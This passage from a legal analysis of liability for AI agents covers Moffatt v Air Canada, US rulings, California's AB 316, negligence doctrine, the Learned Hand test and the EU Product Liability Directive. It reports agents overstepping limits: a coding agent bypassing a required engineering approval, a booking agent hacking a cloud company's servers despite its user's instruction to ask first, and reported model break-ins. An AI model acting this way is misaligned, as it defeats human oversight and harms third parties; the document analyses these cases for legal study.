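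Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt quotes, argue that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". Courts could prevent this by asking whether the employer would have been liable if an employee had done the same thing. This test would extend vicarious liability beyond wrongs committed by people, so courts might prefer to leave the change to legislators.

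Deciding whether the principal was itself careless does not require a theory of what an AI agent is. Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a refund of a few hundred Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver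 and Toronto, applied for the reduced fare within a week and was refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers. Companies are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers, so the argument would have been odd even if a human employee had given the information.

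Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the information was untrue or misleading and that he had reasonably relied on it. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but didn't produce them. Rivers ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

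The decision therefore supports the tool theory. The tribunal based liability on the airline's own carelessness and did not apply agency law or vicarious liability. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools. Even that may overstate its novelty, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and nothing in the decision shows that the chatbot used a language model.

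It is also a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Hedley's message to other private-law scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Rivers didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved, such as whether testing the chatbot on common questions would have been enough. That gap matters little when a company's own website contradicts its chatbot, but it would matter a great deal if an agent made one unusual error after months of testing.

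### What US courts have decided so far

US courts have called AI companies agents and AI software a product, but the main rulings come from early stages of their cases.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used the software. FKKS presents this as a sign that an AI vendor can be directly liable under agency law. The legal agent in that theory is Workday, a company that can consent, owe duties and pay damages, and the ruling doesn't make the software anyone's legal agent. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Neither order decided whether Workday had discriminated.

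*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. That ruling, too, only allowed the case to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows that a user can't always give an agent the authority it needs. Perplexity's Comet agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts at their request and shopped for them. On March 9, 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop this while the case continued. It found Amazon likely to succeed under computer misuse laws because Comet had accessed the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Perplexity's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit when FKKS wrote in June.

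If the ruling stands, a website can exclude an agent even when the account holder wants it there. FKKS warns that this would give platforms a veto over which tools their customers use, and could protect a platform's advertising business as much as its security. The invented firm therefore has a reason to get the bank's agreement before its agent logs in, because the clients' permission may not be enough.

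### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill, which her office calls "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

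California's AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove a case, usually under the existing duty to take ordinary care. The law also expressly preserves any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill that September to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence.

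Suppose the invented firm's clients sue the system provider in California. The provider can't defend itself by saying the agent decided on its own to multiply the payments by ten. It can still show that an update to the bank connection shifted the decimal point, or that the firm had switched off a safety check. It can blame the firm or the bank, but not the agent, because an agent isn't a person or entity that can be at fault.

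AB 316 is difficult to apply when a defendant argues that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The law allows evidence about foreseeability, but an agent's autonomy is often the reason its behaviour was hard to foresee. A skilled lawyer could therefore present much of the forbidden autonomy defence as evidence about foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how far to allow this, and the statute gives them little guidance.

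### When the agent disobeys

IMDA's group found that when an agent follows instructions, the law can "look through" the agent to the person who gave them. Attribution is harder when the agent departs from its instructions. One member described a coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval before releasing a fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval requirement and released the fix.

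Contract law seems able to handle an agent that disobeys its instructions. The company whose agent ignored the $1,000 limit could have enforced it in the payment tool, but the supplier could not have known about it. If companies could disown any order that broke a private instruction, no supplier could safely accept orders from an AI agent. There should be an exception when the supplier could see that something had gone wrong, and the judges in *Quoine v B2C2* disagreed about this exception.

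Attribution is harder when an agent harms strangers. In IMDA's main hypothetical, a user, Alice, asks a personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight and tells it to check with her before any high-impact action. Her card details are in a document held by a cloud company whose service is down, so the agent hacks into the company's servers and accidentally exposes other customers' data. In its written reasoning, the agent classified the hack as high-impact but predicted that Alice would be asleep and the class would fill up.

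If a human assistant had done this, Alice would probably not be liable under agency law, since she had authorised nothing of the kind, but the victims could sue the assistant. With an AI agent, the same rule protects Alice, and the victims have no assistant to sue. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted by Kolt, therefore argues that agency law stops being useful where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most problems. Matthew Oliver, also quoted by Kolt, sees a perverse incentive in tying liability to how much control the principal exercises, because operators could avoid liability by controlling their agents less.

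Treating the agent as a tool can establish who sent an order without establishing who must pay for a break-in. Similarly, a driver whose brakes fail without warning is still driving, but normally isn't liable for the crash unless they were careless.

For businesses, the rules on employees offer a better model, because an employer can't escape vicarious liability just by forbidding what the employee did. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused an accident. The company was liable because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. By the same reasoning, if the payment agent skipped a check the hypothetical firm had told it to make, the firm would still be liable for the result. If the agent hacked a stranger's server, that might be too far outside its job for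 the firm to be liable.

Alice isn't running a business, and it would be harsh to make her pay for a crime she had tried to prevent. Kolt proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Alice could have done little more than stay awake to watch the agent, while the company that supplied it could have tested whether it ignored instructions like hers. Under the company's terms of use, users remain responsible for whatever the agent does. Alice accepted those terms, but the cloud company and the people whose data leaked did not.

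## Judging reasonable care by developers, deployers and users

The cloud company and the people whose data leaked have no contract with the company that supplied Alice's agent, so they would probably have to sue it in negligence. They would need to prove duty, breach, causation, and that their loss was not too remote, meaning too unforeseeable. The hypothetical bookkeeping firm's clients would have to prove the same things against anyone other than the firm. AI agents make each of these harder to prove, but how much harder depends on the defendant.

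### Duty of care

Before finding a duty of care, Singapore's courts ask not only whether the risk was foreseeable but also whether the parties' relationship was close enough (proximity) and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The bookkeeping firm clearly owes its clients a duty because it took charge of their money. The system provider's duty is less clear because it has never dealt with them. Their loss is also purely financial, and English courts rarely allow negligence claims for such loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The clients' best argument is that the provider sold an agent for spending clients' money and knew who would suffer if it failed.

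IMDA's group saw a similar difficulty with Company Y, the supplier of Alice's agent. Y may be in the best position to prevent a break-in, but if it owes a duty to a cloud company it has no dealings with, it seems to owe one to the whole world. Some members replied that control creates proximity, since a company that decides how an agent behaves should have the agent's potential victims in mind. That reply is fairly persuasive here because, although anyone could be the victim, breaking into computers is a narrow class of conduct, so a duty to guard against it would have some limit.

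The case for a developer owing a duty of care weakens as its product becomes more general. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of English law. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrow application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually isn't liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others didn't test enough. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of software that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The company that trained the underlying model may not have had patients in mind. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also finds that the gaps in liability are greatest for model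 developers.

The Taskforce mentions two ways a developer might still owe a duty. First, a company that has issued updates to remove dangers may have taken on a responsibility to users. Although this seems to penalise careful companies, A&O Shearman points out that withholding updates is also risky, because it makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach. Second, a developer might owe a duty if it created a "source of danger" by releasing a system without suitable safeguards when it knew what harm misuse could do. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare and compares these developers to knife manufacturers, who know that some knives will be used in violent crime. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a model can do far more damage. The comparison also doesn't fit Alice's case, because she didn't misuse anything.

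### Breach of the standard of care

Gabison and Xian expect deployers to face claims under US law for negligent selection and negligent supervision of an agent. If the agent then chooses other agents for parts of the task, they expect courts to treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision, because the deployer selected only the original agent.

The Taskforce is stricter with professionals than with ordinary users. According to A&O Shearman, it considers a professional likely to be in breach if they use a new AI system without proper due diligence or don't oversee the results at all. The hypothetical bookkeeping firm should therefore have tested the agent on its own clients' invoices before letting it pay anyone. A professional might also be negligent for *not* using AI. If competent bookkeepers routinely used software to compare payments with purchase orders, a firm that relied on an employee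 to do it could fall below the standard.

Developers' duties are less clear. IMDA's group observed that the designers of a more autonomous agent leave more of the detailed decisions to the system, and nobody has settled how much they should still specify. According to an essay in Noema, the law holds AI developers liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. On that view, a developer may not be liable for harm from a new danger, because no established precaution exists yet. But a company can always give an agent fewer tools or decline to sell it for a particular use. IMDA's group recognised that autonomy is partly a design choice, and courts should be willing to ask whether that choice was reasonable.

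The standard of care should also rise as failures become known. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that deployers report major failures and near-misses to a central database. Ignorance of a recorded problem would then be no defence. Publicity can have a similar effect. A company that now leaves a powerful token where a coding agent can find it has less excuse than PocketOS had.

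### Causation

A claimant usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened but for the breach. This test works well for a missing spending cap, because anyone can calculate when the cap would have stopped the payments. It is hard to apply to careless training, which makes misbehaviour more frequent but does not determine any particular act.

Suppose that a carefully trained agent would break into someone's system in 6 of every million tasks, and that careless training adds 4 more break-ins. Nobody can tell which 4 of the 10 break-ins the carelessness caused, so each victim has a 40% chance of being one of the four, and all ten could lose in court. If careful training would have prevented 6 of the 10, each victim's chance would be 60% and all ten could win, including the four whom the agent would have attacked anyway. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*,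 compares this kind of uncertainty to medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment, and concludes that tort law needs targeted refinements but can otherwise cope.

English law has several ways to deal with missing proof. Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. If a defendant failed to keep relevant records, the court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour, so a system provider that deletes its logs might lose a case it could have won. When several careless parties contribute to a single harm, and no contribution is necessary or sufficient by itself, the claimant may only need to prove that a party "materially contributed to the damage", according to Mishcon de Reya.

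In *Fairchild* (2002), a case about workers with cancer caused by asbestos, the court went further. Nobody could establish scientifically which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so the court accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. That rule would help all ten victims in the training example. But A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied it outside personal injury, so people who lost only money can't rely on it yet.

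IMDA's members disagreed about how serious these problems are. Some thought courts could manage them as they do in other complicated cases. Others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify the fault in a model, since nobody can say how much training data would have been enough.

### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing how it happened

To establish a duty, a claimant must show that some harm to them was foreseeable. They can recover a particular loss only if that *type* of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, was also foreseeable. The defendant generally need not have foreseen how it came about.

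The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The workers' employer was liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

IMDA's paper applies the distinction to a company that uses a trading agent. The company might not foresee that the agent would steal from other people's accounts, but it should foresee that the agent could cause financial losses, at least through bad trades. If courts accept that reasoning, deployers will avoid liability much less often than one might expect when their agents cause harm in surprising ways.

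The Taskforce's wording leaves some doubt about whether English law asks if the act or the harm was foreseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Whittaker's summary refers to unforeseeable *harms*. In the trading example, theft may be an unforeseeable kind of act, but financial loss is a foreseeable kind of harm, so the company could escape liability under the quoted wording but not under Whittaker's. *Hughes* supports Whittaker's version.

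The result also depends on how broadly a court describes the harm in Alice's case. Almost any agent could foreseeably cause "financial loss", but few people would expect an agent that books classes to cause "identity theft after a break-in at a cloud company". IMDA's group thought it arguable that the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation, which would make the losses too remote.

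Some of IMDA's members argued that anyone who builds or uses an agent has foreseen its unpredictability and accepted the risk, because everyone in the industry knows that agents do unexpected things. Taken to its limit, this argument makes liability too broad. If "something unexpected" counts as a type of harm, no harm an agent causes is ever too remote for liability, and a user who forgot one small precaution could be liable for a disaster.

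The argument is more convincing when it concerns known behaviour. IMDA published its paper in May, and by August *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) had reported break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A developer that releases an agent now will find it harder to call a break-in unforeseeable, although a booking assistant works under different conditions from a model in a security test. Alice has less reason than Company Y to know about such incidents, so the same break-in could be foreseeable for Y but not for her.

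### The Alice hypothetical, actor by actor

Alice had taken some care. She set a payment limit on her card, and with every new task she repeated her instruction to ask first, giving purchases as an example. The cloud company's service agreement allowed the maintenance that made her document unavailable. The break-in prolonged the outage, and some of the people whose data leaked then lost money to identity thieves.

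IMDA's group started from what each actor controlled. The table combines the group's findings with two additions for Company Y: the enforced approvals and the instruction to give up.

| Actor | What it controlled | What it could reasonably have done | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose how often it fails to ask for confirmation | How far it must anticipate uses it cannot see |
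| Tooling provider | The software that carries out clicks and typing in the browser | Block websites known to be harmful | Whether it had to do more when its tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | The agent's design, tools, instructions and approval features | Test whether the agent respects limits; enforce approvals in code; make it give up when a document is unavailable; disclose remaining risks | Whether it owed strangers a duty, and what its disclaimer achieves |
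| Alice | The task, her instructions and the data she shared | Ask the agent to consult her, as she did | Whether she also had to watch it work |
| Cloud company | Security of its servers | Take industry-standard precautions, as it did | Whether it had to guard against AI agents in particular |
| People whose data leaked | Where they kept their documents | Nothing that bears on the break-in | Whom they can sue |

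The claim against Company Y seems strongest. Alice's request was only text for the model to interpret, but Y could have turned it into an approval step that the agent couldn't bypass. Y could also have foreseen that a website would go offline, since this happens often, and an assistant needs a harmless way to respond when it does. Stopping would have risked little more than a missed class. The claimants would still need evidence of what Y tested and found, which the hypothetical doesn't supply.

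Alice would be hard to blame even if her instructions had been careless. According to its written reasoning, the agent recognised her request and disregarded it, so better wording probably wouldn't have helped. This holds only if the written reasoning is accurate, which investigators would have to test by replaying the task.

The cloud company could be both a claimant and a defendant. If its security was poor, a court could reduce its damages for contributory negligence, and the customers whose data leaked could sue it too. IMDA's group wondered whether such companies should use tests that distinguish people from software. Requiring these tests seems excessive for now, since many customers want their agents to have access, but that could change as agents become more common.

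IMDA's group also accepted that the break-in might have happened even though every actor took reasonable care. In that case, the victims cannot recover anything in negligence, and any compensation has to come from liability without fault.

### Disclaimers

Company Y's terms make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does and warn that it may take unexpected actions. These terms may shift losses to her under their contract, within the limits of Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act. They may also count as a warning, and so as evidence that Y took care. IMDA's group thought they might also limit Y's duty or prevent a duty from arising.

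That last effect makes little sense against the cloud company and its customers, who couldn't have acted on the terms. The warning might even hurt Y's defence, because Y can't easily claim that it didn't foresee unexpected actions after telling customers to expect them.

A general warning doesn't give the user much to act on either. Suppose Y had written that, in tests, the agent bypassed the approval step in 3 of every 1,000 tasks when the user didn't answer. Alice could have decided not to leave it running at midnight. IMDA's group wanted disclosures that users can understand, and thought developers shouldn't advertise reliability and then rely on sweeping disclaimers. But it recognised that a general-purpose agent can fail in too many ways to list them all.

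Courts may not accept the argument that users should know not to trust AI. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the results and know not to trust AI blindly, and the court rejected both arguments. Strangers harmed by an agent have a stronger case on this point because they can't check anything.

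### The reasonable non-technical user

Company Y marketed its agent to the general public, so IMDA's group proposed judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. She might be expected to read a prominent warning, use the approval features offered, and stop the agent if she saw it trying to log in to a stranger's account. It would be unreasonable to expect her to understand how a model handles conflicting instructions.

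Whether reasonable care requires users to monitor an agent constantly is disputed. If an agent can go wrong at any moment, Alice would have to watch it the whole time, and she would gain little by having it book the class for her. A supplier that advertises its agent as working while customers sleep should also have difficulty arguing that a customer ought to have been monitoring it overnight.

The group worried that separate standards for different levels of skill would be unwieldy, but noted that courts already expect more from executive directors than from non-executive ones. If Alice were a security engineer who had switched off the approval feature, a court could expect more of her. The bookkeeping firm can't claim the lay standard, because it sells a professional service and chose the agent to provide it.

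### The Learned Hand test

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only part of the loss, L is the part it prevents.

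The attendant's hours were apparently 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, but left open whether the barge also needed someone at night. For an agent that makes payments round the clock, whether someone must supervise it at night is the more important question.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm considers the $50,000 hourly cap described earlier. The cap would reduce the overpayment in a six-hour fault from $2,250,000 to $45,000, avoiding a loss of $2,205,000. If it also halts the agent by mistake 300 times a year, and each restart takes $100 of staff time, the cap costs $30,000 a year. Suppose also that a six-hour fault has a 2% chance of happening in any year.

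| Precaution | Share of overpayments recoverable | Burden per year | Expected loss avoided per year | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 cap | None | $30,000 | 2% × $2,205,000 = $44,100 | Yes |
| $50,000 cap | Four-fifths | $30,000 | 2% × $441,000 = $8,820 | No |
| Nine reviewers checking every payment | None | $540,000 | At most 2% × $2,250,000 = $45,000 | No |
| $60,000 cap | Four-fifths | $3,000 | 2% × $439,200 = $8,784 | Yes |

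Reasonable care requires the cap in one of the first two rows but not the other, and the only difference is how much money the suppliers return. It doesn't require the reviewers on either assumption, because they would cost 12 times the loss they could prevent, even if they never missed an error.

The last row assumes that a $60,000 cap almost never halts the agent by mistake and costs only $3,000 a year to maintain. Reasonable care requires this cap even if suppliers return four-fifths of the money. A firm that rejected the $50,000 cap as too expensive could still be negligent for having no cap, because the slightly looser $60,000 cap was cheap. A claimant's lawyer will certainly look for the best available precaution, and whoever applies the test has to do so too.

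### Weaknesses of the test

Nobody knows whether the yearly probability of a fault is 2%. If the money is unrecoverable, the $50,000 cap is required once that probability exceeds about 1.4%, or one fault in 74 years. If four-fifths of the money is recoverable, the threshold is 6.8%, or one fault in 15 years. A firm that has used its agent for two years without a fault can't tell whether its risk is above or below either threshold.

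People tend to overestimate how likely a fault was once it has happened, and Htin argues that this hindsight bias is especially harmful with AI. Engineers can reconstruct why a bolt broke and say what a careful person would have foreseen, but if nobody can explain why a model failed, a court may infer carelessness from the accident alone. The best protection is records made before the fault, including the estimate the firm used to choose its cap.

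The burden can be just as uncertain. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see. Doctors therefore can't verify each result by eye, so the burden of requiring them to is practically infinite, and the hospital is not negligent under the formula. But the hospital considered the wrong precaution. It could test the tool on patients whose diagnoses are already known, at a cost that can be estimated.

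The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, although the firm pays for the cap and the clients lose the money. Even if suppliers return four-fifths of that money within two months, a client that couldn't pay its staff in the meantime has suffered a harm that the $8,820 leaves out. Leaked medical records or a death are even harder to price. Partly for these reasons, courts usually weigh the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden without multiplying anything.

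The result changes again when one company supplies many others. Suppose the system provider has 500 customers like the bookkeeping firm, and an automatic check against purchase orders would cost it $200,000 a year, or $400 per customer. Each customer's clients have a 2% chance each year of losing $450,000 after recoveries, so the expected annual loss across all customers is $4.5 million. Reasonable care plainly requires the provider to add the check. A single firm that had to build the same check itself for $20,000 a year might reasonably decline, because its own clients' expected annual loss is only $9,000.

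### The overseer who takes the blame

When a company assigns someone to monitor an AI system, that person may take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess children's risk of abuse. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

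Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The case supports the worry only in part. People lose concentration when they watch a system that nearly always works, and Uber designed the job that way. But a driver who had been watching the road could probably have braked.

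The hypothetical firm's night reviewer is a clearer case. The tenfold fault sends the reviewer 83 payments an hour, but the reviewer can check only 30, and the software may release the rest unread.

Negligence law offers a partial answer, because the test is what a reasonable person in the same position would have done. No reasonable reviewer could have read the other 53 payments, so failing to read them isn't a breach of duty. The proper defendant is the firm that set the staffing and the automatic release. Even a careless reviewer would seldom have to pay damages, since the employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness. But the reviewer could still face dismissal, professional discipline or, as in Arizona, prosecution.

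Htin would therefore place more specific duties on companies. Deployers would have to design the overseer's role around what people can do, for example by having a judge record their own reasoning before seeing a risk score, and train staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough for people to oversee. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This presumption would help claimants considerably. But a company can complete all the paperwork such a standard requires and still sell an agent that ignores its users, so compliance should count as evidence of care but not as conclusive proof.

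Legislators can also protect the overseer directly. A policy brief by the think tank interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in charge of a self-driving car isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. The rule depends on a clear division between when the car is driving and when the person is, and there is no such division when an office agent asks for approval every few minutes. Complete immunity would also remove one reason for overseers to pay attention. It seems better to protect those who lacked the evidence, time or authority to intervene, and hold the rest to the ordinary standard of care.

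The Taskforce considers professionals who exercise no oversight likely to be negligent. If courts apply this view mechanically, they could make the problem worse, because a firm might hire one overworked reviewer mainly to show that it had some oversight. Courts can prevent this by asking what the reviewer was able to stop.

### Dividing the loss among several careless parties

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's clients are still $450,000 short after the suppliers have repaid what they can. A court finds the firm careless for not setting a cap and the system provider careless for leaving out the check against purchase orders. It holds the firm 60% responsible and the provider 40%.

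In England, the clients could generally claim the full $450,000 from either company, which could then recover the other's share under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The firm would end up paying $270,000 and the provider $180,000. If the provider were insolvent, the firm would have to pay everything. Many US states limit a defendant's liability to its own share in at least some cases, so the clients might be unable to recover the insolvent provider's $180,000.

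A&O Shearman calls companies like the provider the "squeezed middle". If the error began in the model, the provider might want to recover its $180,000 from the model developer. But a contract that capped the developer's liability at $20,000 would leave the provider to bear the other $160,000.

Contributory negligence can reduce what a claimant receives but never eliminates the claim. The Taskforce's examples, quoted by Pinsent Masons, include a user who ignores warnings or fails to intervene when errors first appear. If one client saw the overpayments in its banking app at 3 a.m. and told nobody until noon, a court might reduce its $9,000 claim by a fifth, to $7,200, but it would not reduce the claim of a client who was asleep.

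### A checklist for assigning care

These questions apply to each actor in turn and concern its position before the harm occurred. The last column gives answers for the invented payment agent.

| Basis | Question | Why it matters | The payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Could this actor have prevented, limited or stopped the harmful action? | Without that power, it may owe a warning at most | The firm, the provider and the bank could; a sleeping client could not |
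| Control | Did it give up a control it had? | Its own choice should not excuse it | The firm did if it switched off the provider's check |
| Control | Did the named overseer have the evidence, time and authority to act? | If not, examine whoever designed the role | The night reviewer had time for only 30 of 83 payments an hour |
| Knowledge | What did it know, or should it have known, about this type of harm? | Later discoveries do not count | Both companies should have expected some wrong payments |
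| Knowledge | Did it tell others what they needed to know, in terms they could act on? | A general disclaimer prevents little | "Recheck amounts after every bank update" would have helped |
| Cost | What was the cheapest effective precaution, and who could take it most cheaply? | That actor has the weakest excuse for not acting | The provider could build one check for all 500 customers |
| Cost | Does the answer change if the probability is halved or doubled? | If it does, common practice and the severity of the harm deserve more weight | It can for the $50,000 cap, but not for the provider's check |
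| Cost | Would the precaution probably have prevented this harm? | Otherwise the breach did not cause the loss | Yes, unless the error entered after the check |

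## Liability without fault and losses nobody could foresee

Suppose the hypothetical bookkeeping firm and its system provider both did everything reasonable care required. The firm set the $60,000 hourly cap, the provider added the check against purchase orders, and both tested the agent. Then an update to the bank connection shifts a decimal point after the check has run. The cap limits the overpayment to $54,000, and $10,800 is still missing after the suppliers have repaid what they can.

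The law can leave such a loss with the victim, put it on one company, or share it among several. As its clients' legal agent, the firm probably has to repay them and bear the $10,800 itself, unless its contract with the provider allocates the loss differently. The people whose data leaked in the Alice hypothetical have no such claim, so they recover nothing under negligence law if everyone took care.

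IMDA's group left open who should bear unforeseeable losses, but suggested considering what each company disclosed, who benefits from the agent, and how reasonable relying on the agent was. Those factors favour the strangers, who gained nothing from Alice's agent and never relied on it.

Spreading a loss can also make it easier to bear. Suppose each of the provider's 500 customers has a 2% chance a year of a fault like this one. About ten will have one each year, at a total cost of $108,000. If customers bear their own losses, those ten firms lose $10,800 each. If the provider covers the losses and raises its prices to match, every customer pays an extra $216 a year. But one bad update could hit all 500 customers on the same night and cost the provider $5.4 million, or 50 years of expected losses.

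### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU makes manufacturers pay for some losses whether or not they were careless. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products first sold or used commercially in the EU after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it to December 8. Older agents stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can make one count as a new product.

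A directive needs national legislation to take full effect. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs by late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other member states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. More have probably finished since. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, told German readers on December 1 that the new rules would cover apps and AI systems from December 9, which suggests that Germany has finished too. Austria's government had yet to put a bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Northern Ireland has the same deadline although it is outside the EU, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes.

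The delay matters because a claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria legislates, its courts can interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, but they can't apply the new rules directly.

### Defects, and who answers for them

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Liability is strict, but the claimant still has to show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

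A court must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, the products it will probably connect to, and its ability to learn after release. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), say that a manufacturer should remain liable for harm if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". They add that it can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The warning in Alice's terms of use that her agent may take unexpected actions would therefore give its supplier little protection.

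It remains unclear how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an agent. If an agent breaks into someone's computer once in a million tasks, a court could call that a defect, since nobody expects a booking assistant to commit crimes. Alternatively, it could accept that a general-purpose product will sometimes fail. The first view seems better for illegal acts, but ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong class, are harder to judge.

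The system provider counts as the manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name. The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A deployer that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive, but one that builds an agent for its own use is a manufacturer.

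Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody supplies it commercially. A company that builds a commercial agent on an open-source model exempted this way is still liable for the model's defects, and can't recover compensation from the model's maker under the directive.

### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. This would help claimants in cases involving agents, because most of them could do little with millions of lines of raw logs.

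The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A missing log can be enough for the court to presume a defect if the law requires the product to keep one. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.

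A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. Under the recitals, the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", so their courts may apply the presumption more readily, if EU law allows the difference.

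The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It also has a defence that bears directly on unforeseeable losses, because it escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company itself knew.

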